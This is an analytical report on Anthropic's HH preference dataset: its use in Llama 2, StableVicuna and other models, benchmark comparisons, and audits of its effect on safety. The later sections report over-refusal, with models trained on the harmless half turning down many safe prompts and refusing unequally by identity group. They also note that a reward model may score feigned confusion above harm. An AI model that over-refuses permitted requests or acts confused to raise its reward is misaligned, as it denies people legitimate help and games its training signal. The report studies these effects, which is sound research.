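In the blue sky example, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, and the loss without a margin is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Anthropic's records don't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, so they could not supply graded margins.

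Anthropic's preference pairs influenced every Llama 2 chat model because Meta trained its reward models partly on them. Meta used only rejection sampling through the fourth of five rounds of RLHF, then added PPO. It sampled answers only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones, including the 7-billion-parameter model, on the answers that the reward models picked. Meta did not train Llama 2-Chat to imitate Anthropic's replies at this stage, which was consistent with how Anthropic intended developers to use the data.

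### How much of Llama 2's preference data came from Anthropic

Touvron and colleagues give the number of comparisons in each source and the average length of an example, meaning a prompt with one answer. Multiplying the two gives each source's approximate share of the text:

| Source | Comparisons | Tokens per example | Share of comparisons | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 251.5 | 4.2% | 1.8% |
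| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 152.5 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 440.2 | 35.6% | 26.3% |
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 798.5 | 48.6% | 65.1% |
| All sources, including smaller ones | 2,919,326 | 595.7 | 100% | 100% |

The two halves of Anthropic's data contain 166,353 comparisons, about 98% of the published file. They make up 5.7% of all comparisons but about 2.2% of the tokens, because the conversations and replies are short. Replies in the harmless half average 46 tokens, compared with 234 in Meta's data. The share of comparisons is more useful here because each pair counts once in the loss, regardless of the length of its answers.

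Neither figure is Anthropic's share of what the reward models trained on. The table describes a pool, and Meta drew on the pool unevenly. The safety model got every harmless pair from Anthropic but only a small sample of the million pairs from Stack Exchange. If S is the number of Meta's own safety pairs, then Anthropic's harmless half made up this fraction of the safety model's training mixture:

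0.9 × 43,966 / (S + 43,966)

Meta's combined total of 1,418,091 comparisons doesn't show how many were about safety. If 200,000 were, Anthropic's harmless half would make up 16% of the safety model's training data, and if a million were, it would make up 3.8%. Even if all of Meta's comparisons had been about safety, which they weren't, the share would be 2.7%. The harmless half therefore had at least 1.8 times as much weight in the safety model as its 1.5% share of the pool suggests, and possibly ten times as much.

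Anthropic supplied about 11% of the open comparisons, and Stack Exchange supplied 69%. Meta's description could mean that open data made up either a quarter or a third of the helpfulness model's mixture. If Meta sampled all open pairs at the same rate, Anthropic's data made up around 3% or 4% of that mixture, less than its share of the open comparisons.

The shares also changed over time. Early on, Meta had few labels of its own, so most of its preference data came from the open datasets. Among these, only Anthropic's harmless half was about harm. The others compare summaries, answers to factual questions, forum posts and responses to instructions. Without the harmless half, Meta could still have started a helpfulness reward model with a million forum votes, but its list would have contained no open data for starting a safety reward model.

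### Questions without the old answers

Reward models work best on answers like the ones they trained on, so preference data becomes less useful over time, though its questions stay useful for longer than its answers. For BeaverTails, researchers at Peking University kept questions from Anthropic's red-team data and had a language model write new answers for their annotators to label. Meta prepared training data for its guard model, Llama Guard, in much the same way.

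In its 2024 technical reports on Phi-3 and Phi-4, Microsoft lists the HH data and BeaverTails as sources for safety post-training, alongside datasets it generated itself. It also says it modified the public data, taking inspiration from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a study in which Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write safe answers to questions from Anthropic's red-team transcripts. Microsoft doesn't specify which half of the HH data it used or what it changed. Its purpose is clearer than MosaicML's, since it used the data to reduce particular categories of harm rather than to enlarge a set of instructions.

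### Training software that came with the data as its example

Many developers probably first encountered the HH data in a tutorial. In 2023, several groups released software that made RLHF much easier to run, and anyone testing it needed preference pairs.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat takes a pretrained model through SFT, reward modelling and RLHF with a single script. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, trained a 13-billion-parameter assistant in 13.6 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. SFT took 2.5 hours, training the 350-million-parameter reward model took 15 minutes, and reinforcement learning took 10.8 hours. They estimated that the reinforcement learning stage would cost $290 on a faster machine. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter assistant took just over two hours on one GPU.

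Once computing was this cheap, human judgements were the largest expense, and the HH data provided them for free. DeepSpeed-Chat's example scripts used a repackaged version of the data by default. In *DeepSpeed Chat OPT 1.3B 3 3 3datasets*, one user followed these scripts to train a small model on three datasets, including a copy of the full HH data. Another user on Hugging Face combined the same copy with WebGPT comparisons and Stanford's Reddit votes.

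Stability AI trained StableVicuna with trlX, a library that Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) describe in *trlX*. The library's code includes ready-made scripts for the HH data. Stability AI called the public datasets and trlX the "backbone" of StableVicuna, and any other small team could download both.

Software examples can also determine which part of a dataset people use, and how. torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, includes a built-in loader for the helpful half of the HH data. A developer who relies on this loader alone gets no comparisons about harm. Alibaba's tutorial for ChatLearn, its training software, uses the HH data starting with the first stage, SFT, for which it shows how to convert the records into questions and answers. A beginner who follows the tutorial does what Anthropic's dataset card advises against, most likely without having read the card.

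### What a count of 200 models shows

These are the users whose own documents, or a later developer's in the case of Open Assistant, record how they used the data:

| Model | Use of the HH data | Which half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, safety reward model | Pairs for a reward model | All of the harmless half, plus a little helpfulness data |
| Llama 2-Chat, helpfulness reward model | Pairs for a reward model | A sample of the open data, which included both |
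| StableVicuna | Pairs for a reward model | Both |
| Open Assistant's DeBERTa model | Pairs for a reward model | Not specified |
| Koala | SFT with markers for good and bad replies | Both |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha | SFT | Both |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | SFT | A subset, half not specified |
| MPT-7B-Chat | SFT | Not specified |
| Phi-3 and Phi-4 | Safety post-training, after changes | Not specified |

In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues write that developers have used the HH data to train more than 200 models. The number comes from a search for models whose cards list the dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

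The filter misses some important cases because it depends on developers naming Anthropic's original dataset. IBM's card for MPT-7B-Instruct2 lists MosaicML's mixture instead, although that mixture is mostly Anthropic's data. Other cards list one of the repackaged copies. The filter also misses any developer who lists no datasets.

The count also treats every listed model equally, so a student's tutorial exercise adds as much as a model with a million users, and five uploaded versions of one experiment add five to the total. The filter doesn't show whether a model used the data for SFT or reward modelling, or whether it used the helpful or the harmless half. The count is good evidence that many people could obtain the data and get it to work, but the entry for Llama 2 in the table above is more useful for judging whether the release made chatbots safer.

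### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers who published their preference data mostly published pairs written by language models. In many of the pairs that the Allen Institute for AI released for Olmo 3, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because the larger model's answer is nearly always better. Hugging Face used pairs from the same two models to train the reasoning mode of SmolLM3, its small open model of July 2025, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 pairs to train the ordinary mode. Neither developer lists the HH pairs as a source.

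Nvidia still uses human preferences. For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, it names HelpSteer3, a successor to its own HelpSteer data, and votes from a public site where people compare chatbots. Anthropic's HH data probably also reached this model indirectly, as crowdworkers' attacks without the original replies or preference labels. Nvidia drew some of the unsafe prompts for SFT from its own content-safety dataset, which it had built partly from questions in the harmless half of the HH data, with new answers from a Mistral model.

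The leading Chinese developers explain their methods but publish less of their data. DeepSeek reported using 66,000 preference pairs to train the helpfulness reward model behind R1, with its own V3 model as the judge. Alibaba's Qwen team reported training a reward model for Qwen3 on human preferences. Neither released the pairs, so outsiders can't check whether they include any of Anthropic's. Alibaba's ChatLearn tutorial shows that its engineers had the HH files, but not that they used them to train Qwen.

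The files are still easy to get. AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue, updated its entry for the HH data in August 2026. That entry had three downloads, while Hugging Face's counter showed about 31,900.

At least one user has trained a current model on Anthropic's data. According to its Hugging Face card, *Olmo-HH-Helpful* is a version of Olmo 3 trained with DPO on the earliest batch of Anthropic's helpfulness data. The card shows no connection between the user and Olmo's makers. It cites the Olmo 3 report of December 2025, so the run is almost certainly no older than that. The Allen Institute had released its training code and the model's SFT checkpoint, so the user could substitute Anthropic's pairs and leave the rest of the recipe unchanged. The user also trained four variants, each on only the top or bottom half of the pairs as ranked for "gender equity" or "methodical rigor". The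 aim seems to have been to test how the choice of data changes a model, more than to build a better assistant.

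## How much the data added to usefulness

A *recipe* for a usable assistant has six parts: a base model (the pretrained network), example answers for SFT, preference data, a training algorithm, working code, and know-how (which steps matter and which settings work). Free preference data is very useful to a developer who already has the other five, but it adds little without a good base model. The user who trained Olmo 3 on Anthropic's pairs needed only those pairs, because the Allen Institute had already published the other parts. Outside developers in 2022 had much less to build on.

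### Which parts the releases supplied

| Part | Where open-weight developers got it in 2022 and 2023 | What safety researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mostly Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 | Nothing |
| Example answers | Text from OpenAI's models; answers by volunteers, employees and paid annotators | HH replies, which Anthropic advised against imitating |
| Preference data | HH data, OpenAI's comparisons, forum votes, Open Assistant's rankings | The HH data and OpenAI's comparisons |
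| Algorithm | PPO, published in 2017, and DPO, published in 2023 | Papers on applying PPO to language models |
| Working code | trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat, Alpaca's training scripts | Little, though several toolmakers used the HH data as their example |
| Know-how | Papers, and trial and error | The InstructGPT and HH papers |

The HH files fill one row of this table, and part of another if a developer ignores the dataset card. The know-how came from papers, which a laboratory can publish without releasing the data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The HH paper and the HH data should therefore be credited separately.

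### What Anthropic's paper taught

In 2022 many researchers worried that preference training would make a model lose some of its abilities, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without RLHF on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. The small models did much worse after RLHF. When shown only the question, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on every test except a trivia quiz, a gain Bai and colleagues called an *alignment bonus*. When a few solved examples came before the question, these large models did about as well with RLHF as without it.

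That pattern suggests RLHF taught the large models little new knowledge. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires. If RLHF helps only when those examples are missing, it has probably taught the model to work out what kind of answer a question requires.

The results on programming support the same conclusion. Anthropic's crowdworkers had hardly discussed code, yet RLHF on their preferences helped large models already fine-tuned on Python to complete more functions correctly. Bai and colleagues called the improvements modest, and found that prompting the code model with a couple of worked examples, without RLHF, worked slightly better. They also noted that 52-billion-parameter models had written most of the replies in the data, which may have favoured large models.

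Still, helpfulness data should be counted as capability data because training on it raised scores on tests unrelated to harm. Bai and colleagues expected models finetuned for alignment to be more user-friendly and saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". A company that cared only about sales would also want the helpfulness data, which makes up most of the HH set.

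Followers also learned from the paper which steps they could skip. OpenAI had started with SFT on example answers and mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning to protect the model's abilities. Anthropic did neither and listed only three steps as essential: collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it, and running RLHF.

Anthropic also tested whether newer data works better than older data by training two assistants on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first assistant's data came entirely from the first tranche, while the second's was drawn equally from all three and included replies from recent RLHF-trained models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Other developers could apply this finding without downloading the data, and it is a reason not to rely on someone else's dataset for long.

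It is hard to say how much the paper changed other developers' plans. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had appeared shortly before and described much the same method. Anthropic mainly added confirmation from a second laboratory, which used its own models and annotators to make the method work for open-ended conversation and found almost no loss of ability. That was probably useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for a large set of comparisons, but it would have been just as useful if Anthropic had kept the data private.

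### One model, 14 preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues measured the effect of the data itself most directly. They started with Tülu 2 13B, an assistant that the Allen Institute had made from a pretrained Llama 2 model using only SFT, and trained separate copies of it with DPO, each on a different preference dataset. They used 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried two ways of scoring it. They had chosen the training settings in pilot runs on HH and UltraFeedback, so the settings shouldn't have put the HH data at a disadvantage.

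UltraFeedback is an example of AI feedback. Several language models of varying strength answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers on separate qualities. Ivison and colleagues tested every copy on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories that count equally towards the average. These are some of the results:

| Preference data | Pairs | Average | Instruction following | Safety | Truthfulness | Coding | Reasoning | Factuality |
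|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| HH | 158,530 | 58.1 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 54.7 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 55.2 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 500,000 | 57.8 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 50.4 | 55.7 |
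| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 55.3 |

The HH data raised the average by 1.3 points, slightly more than any other human-labelled set. UltraFeedback raised it by 4.2 points with well under half as many pairs as HH. HelpSteer raised it by almost as much as HH did, with about one-seventeenth as many pairs.

HH's gain came entirely from truthfulness. That category has one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model avoids repeating common falsehoods while still giving an informative answer. The average of the other five categories fell slightly, from 56.9 to 56.6. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and Bai and colleagues thought this explained why their own models became more honest. But Stack Exchange votes raised truthfulness even more, and those voters had no such instruction. The gain depends heavily on the amount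 of data. When Ivison and colleagues cut both sets to 60,908 pairs, HH's truthfulness score under DPO fell from 65.6 to 60.0 and Stack Exchange's gain disappeared.

Instruction following is the category closest to usefulness. HH raised the instruction-following score by 1.2 points and UltraFeedback raised it by 8.6. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, raised it by 6.5 points but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspected that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

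A further experiment makes it less likely that HH did poorly mainly because early assistants wrote its replies. Ivison and colleagues took 10,000 pairs each from the strong, middling and weak models in UltraFeedback and trained on each set separately. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models that wrote the answers barely mattered. The choice of prompts mattered more, and they concluded that the quality of the judgements did too. Scoring each aspect of an answer separately and averaging the scores also worked slightly better than giving a single overall score, at 61.0 against 60.3. HH has a single verdict per pair, and Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with it.

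### Better reward models, similar assistants

DPO might have understated the value of the HH data, since Anthropic had meant developers to train reward models on it. Ivison and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on 60,908 HH pairs and ran PPO against it. The resulting model averaged 57.9, compared with 57.8 for DPO on the same pairs. With UltraFeedback data, PPO averaged 62.2.

They also tried to improve the reward model by making it larger or by training it on a mixture of six datasets, including HH. The mixture raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the assistant trained with that reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 reached with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone.

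Increasing the UltraFeedback reward model to 70 billion parameters raised the assistant's average only to 62.8. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy on school word problems rose from 53% to 58%, and other scores hardly moved. A developer could therefore add HH to its reward model's training data, get a more accurate reward model, and still end up with much the same assistant.

The same set of experiments gives a rough size for several parts of the recipe:

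| Change | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| SFT on plain Llama 2 13B (five categories, without instruction following) | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B as the base model instead of Llama 2 13B, with the same SFT data | 4.5 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, after SFT | 4.2 |
| DPO on HH, after SFT | 1.3 |
| PPO instead of DPO, with UltraFeedback | 1.2 |
| A 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | 0.6 |

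These gains would differ in another order or with other data, so they don't give a general formula. But SFT added far more than everything after it. On the five categories with scores for the plain model, SFT raised the average from 37.0 to 59.3, and HH then raised it to 60.6.

### What this design can and cannot show

Ivison and colleagues changed only the preference data, so the differences between rows are good evidence of how the datasets compare for this model. They are weaker evidence of how useful HH was to a developer in early 2023. Tülu 2 was already a competent assistant before it was trained on preference pairs, and its safety score left little room for improvement. UltraFeedback was also not available as an alternative until October 2023.

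The starting point may also explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's results. Bai and colleagues found a gain at 13 billion parameters, while HH training slightly lowered Tülu 2's scores for factuality, reasoning and coding. If Anthropic's gain came mainly from learning to respond to questions, SFT had probably already produced it in Tülu 2.

The design has other limits. It used both halves of the HH data together, so the results don't show the effect of the helpful half alone. Most of the results come from a single family of models, as Ivison and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the three instruction-following benchmarks use a language model as judge, which may favour a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. I don't think this could explain all of UltraFeedback's lead, because it also did better in reasoning, coding and truthfulness, where the scoring doesn't depend on GPT-4's preferences.

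### Comparisons from 2025

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a similar test with newer models. They trained eight SFT models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on each of five preference datasets and scored them on 14 benchmarks. They chose datasets that appeared often in research papers and catalogues, and HH was not among them.

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 preference data was the best of the five datasets, raising the overall score of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters from 50.1 to 54.0. Much of that gain came in areas that Anthropic's crowdworkers had barely covered. The model's score rose from 12.1 to 22.7 on a set of hard mathematics problems and from 57.9 to 67.2 on a programming test. HelpSteer added only 0.4 points overall.

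Djuhera and colleagues then built a sixth set, UltraMix, by filtering the other five. In four of them, an independent reward model's scores had matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. They kept mainly pairs with clear prompts and a chosen answer that the reward model also scored higher. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and raised the same Llama model's score to 56.0. It also improved all the other models, including a one-billion-parameter model that rose from 33.3 to 38.7. The alignment tax that Anthropic saw on small models in 2022 is therefore avoidable, at least with newer data and methods.

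*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper from Nvidia (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is more critical of HH's age and rates its quality and diversity as poor, citing weak models, limited checks on annotators and simple prompts. The paper presents a competing dataset and does not test HH, so the rating is an opinion about how Anthropic made the data, not a measurement of the data's effect.

### The data came first, the assistants a year later

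If preference data had been the missing ingredient, open assistants should have followed soon after Anthropic published the helpful half of HH in April 2022. The main wave came about a year later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes the helpfulness data |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers |
| 13 March 2023 | Stanford announces Alpaca |
| 30 March 2023 | A group of university researchers announces Vicuna |
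| April 2023 | Koala and StableVicuna appear, both trained partly on HH data |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 |

LLaMA came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, according to *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. Meta's own paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 despite being less than a tenth of its size. A university group could afford to fine-tune a model like that. The programmer Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that within a few days in March, people had the smallest LLaMA model running, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi and on a phone.

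In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) said that a good assistant was hard to build on an academic budget because it needed a strong pretrained model and good instruction data. LLaMA provided the model. To get the data, they used 175 human-written tasks as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which produced 52,000 more, with answers, for under $500. SFT on the smallest LLaMA model then took three hours and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and used single questions, but it was enough to show other groups that the approach worked.

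LMSYS trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at around $300. GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT's and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score, in what the team called a "fun and non-scientific" evaluation. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because plain LLaMA, with no assistant training, got 74% of Vicuna's score on the same scale.

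Neither the Alpaca team nor the Vicuna team used preference pairs. Their models benefited from human preferences indirectly, because they learned from the answers of models that OpenAI had trained with its own private human feedback. StableVicuna did use HH for RLHF, but it started from Vicuna, which could already hold a conversation. Koala is harder to classify. Geng and colleagues report that users often preferred it to Alpaca and rated it at least equal to ChatGPT in over half of cases, but its training data mixed HH pairs with a large amount of ChatGPT text.

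The dates show that the HH data was not enough to start the wave. It probably wasn't necessary either, since Alpaca and Vicuna were built without it. HH could still have been useful, though. Easy-to-use RLHF software and DPO also arrived in 2023, so some developers may have wanted to use the pairs earlier but lacked the tools.

### A thousand examples

Alpaca and Vicuna don't rule out the possibility that an assistant needs preference training, if only in the model it imitates. To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference data and no answers from a stronger chatbot. Three quarters of these examples came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 in a consistent style and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

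Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca that used the same base model and 52 times as many examples. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of LIMA's answers more closely and found that 88% met the prompt's requirements and half were excellent.

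Multi-turn chat was weaker at first because none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

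Comparing LIMA with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because they were built on different base models. LIMA was also less dependable than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a poor answer. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Still, a good base model and a thousand carefully chosen examples gave a developer in 2023 most of what a usable assistant needed.

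### Preference data and the best models

Defenders of preference data can reply that the first usable assistants are the wrong test, because getting a model to answer questions is easy and preferences matter when developers try to improve a good assistant. LIMA's results fit this view. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's 57% of the time and Claude's 54% of the time, and both of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback.

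Ivison and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing two assistants built on the same Llama 2 13B base. Vicuna 1.5, a later version of Vicuna, scored 45.8 on instruction following and 62.8 on truthfulness. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had been through several rounds of RLHF, scored 51.2 and 88.0, but did much worse at reasoning, with 24.7 against Vicuna's 39.3. The two models also differed in their SFT data.

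The largest gain comes from Nvidia, where Wang and colleagues further trained Llama 3.3 70B, already a finished assistant when Meta released it, against a reward model built on their new human preference data. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, above the 79.3 of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024.

Part of that rise may reflect style. The reward model behind it was highly sensitive to length. It picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. A second reward model, trained on the multilingual part of the data, was much less sensitive to length, and it raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8.

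The reply is therefore probably right about preference data in general, but it is a weaker argument for HH in particular. Nvidia used more than 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists, and collected three to five judgements on each pair of answers from recent models. Meta, too, relied mostly on its own comparisons by the end of its work on Llama 2. The developers who gained most from preference training could afford to collect or generate new preferences, and the HH data at most helped them start sooner.

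## How much the data added to safety

A chatbot that answered every message with "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would refuse all harmful requests but be useless, so refusal rates need careful interpretation. Below, *refusal* means turning down a harmful request, and *over-refusal* means turning down a harmless one, often because it resembles a harmful one ("How can I kill weeds?"). *Deeper safety* means avoiding harm in situations that no test covers, however the user words the request.

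Refusal rates are weak evidence of deeper safety. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a model with no safety training gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with hateful claims, but unsafe ones when told to write arguments for those claims. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) found in *TuCo* that fine-tuning influences a model's internal computation more on some prompts than on others, so good behaviour on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

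### What crowdworkers accepted as harmless

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations from the harmless half of the HH data, a random tenth, and judged the chosen reply in each. They sorted the replies into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The assistant declined for reasons of safety, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The assistant did no harm only because it failed to answer: it repeated the question, asked for more information or wrote nonsense. Asked for a list of perverse words, one assistant replied with the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".
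- 43.7% were harmful. The assistant helped with the request or insulted a minority group, and the worker chose the reply because the other one was worse.

With a sample this large, chance should move these figures by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Disagreement about what counts as harmful is a bigger source of error. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The totals hardly changed, though, with 162 replies labelled harmful in one round and 170 in the other.

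Most of the prompts concern crime, drugs, violence, slurs or private information, but some crowdworkers asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. The files don't record severity, so a pair about a harmless question counts as much in training as a pair about a violent crime.

The unhelpful replies are a subtler problem for a reward model than the harmful ones. If workers preferred a confused assistant to a harmful one, a reward model will learn to score confusion above harm, and an assistant optimized against it can then raise its score by acting confused.

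### Training with and without the harmless half

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small base models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They picked old models because newer ones might already have learned to refuse. They trained one copy of each model on the helpful half alone and another on the full HH data. They trained a third on a filtered version without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

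They then gave each model the XSTest prompts, sampled 25 answers to each and searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". These are the shares they counted as refusals:

| Base model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful half | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full HH | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered HH | 49.2% | 23.2% |
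| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful half | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full HH | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered HH | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful half | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full HH | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered HH | 59.3% | 21.4% |

Models trained on the helpful half of the data refused almost nothing. Adding the harmless half raised refusals of unsafe prompts to between 44% and 63%, but it also led the models to refuse between a sixth and a third of safe prompts.

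The gap between the two refusal rates shows how well a model distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones, since a model that refused at random would refuse both equally often. With the full data, the gap was 28 percentage points for GPT-2 and Pythia and 37 for OPT. Because XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones, these gaps show a real but modest ability to tell them apart.

Many of the refusals expressed confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full data and in 0.1% of those from GPT-2 trained on the helpful half. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data produced an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question, while the version trained on the helpful half produced an attempt at an answer. One would expect this from training on chosen replies when nearly half of them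 were failures.

### Refusals that depend on the group

Over-refusal also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts about discrimination from XSTest and inserted each of 50 identity terms, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full HH data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for the term "young" and 20% for "older".

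The likely cause is that "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless half of the data, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke abuse, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful half. A model can learn from this to associate certain groups with harmful conversations.

The safe prompts behind the 92% figure are nonsense questions about real groups, like "why can gay people not time travel?", so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. A confused reply to a nonsense question is understandable, but every group got the same questions, so the differences between groups are still evidence of unequal treatment.

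Filtering out the identity terms removed about 4% of the training pairs and lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by almost a third. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, so the gap between the two rates narrowed only from 28 points to 26. The gap shrank from 28 to 22 for Pythia and grew by about one point for OPT. Filtering mostly made the models less inclined to refuse without improving their judgment of when to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues built the filtered set to test their explanation and did not present it as an improved dataset.

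### How far the audit's results carry

None of the three models has more than 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Larger models might learn a subtler rule from the same pairs. They might also have less to learn, since HH training barely raised Tülu 2's already high safety score in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

Phrase matching also counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal, and it can overlook a tactful answer that declines without any of the listed phrases. A second measure partly addresses this problem. Chehbouni and colleagues gave the models the openings of toxic web texts and used a classifier to score the continuations for toxicity. GPT-2 trained on the helpful half produced something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 54% of these openings, compared with 16% after training on the full data. For the other two models, the figure fell from 65% to 44% and from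 60% to 49%. Adding the harmless half therefore reduced toxic text, although a confused model would also write less of it.

The audit's training method also differed from Meta's. Its SFT stage trained each model to imitate the confused and harmful replies directly, while Meta used the harmless half of the data only to train a reward model. The audit is therefore better evidence about small developers who downloaded the files and followed a standard DPO recipe than about Meta.

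### New answers to the old questions

Several groups judged the malicious questions more useful than the assistants' replies. Bianchi and colleagues considered both the HH data and Anthropic's red-team transcripts unsuitable for safety training unmodified, because the replies to malicious questions were often too generic to serve as refusals. They randomly selected 2,000 questions from the transcripts, had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as instructions and answer them safely, and checked the results by hand. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca's dataset, plus between 0 and 2,000 of the safety examples.

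Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, substantially reduced harm. General ability didn't suffer. When ChatGPT compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, the model won 30% of the time with no safety examples and 34% with 500, a difference within the noise. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed similar patterns.

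When the number of safety examples was increased to 2,000, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts. The training answers were proper refusals, not expressions of confusion, so poor answers can't be the only reason safety data causes over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected the training set had too few harmless questions that sound dangerous. The harmlessness half of the HH data has the same weakness, since its prompts come from people who were trying to cause trouble.

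The wording of the training examples also mattered. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions did. Their refusals therefore depended partly on how a request was phrased, even when its content was the same. Anthropic's red-teamers often wrote questions, so a developer who used their prompts unchanged would have got less protection than one who rewrote them as instructions.

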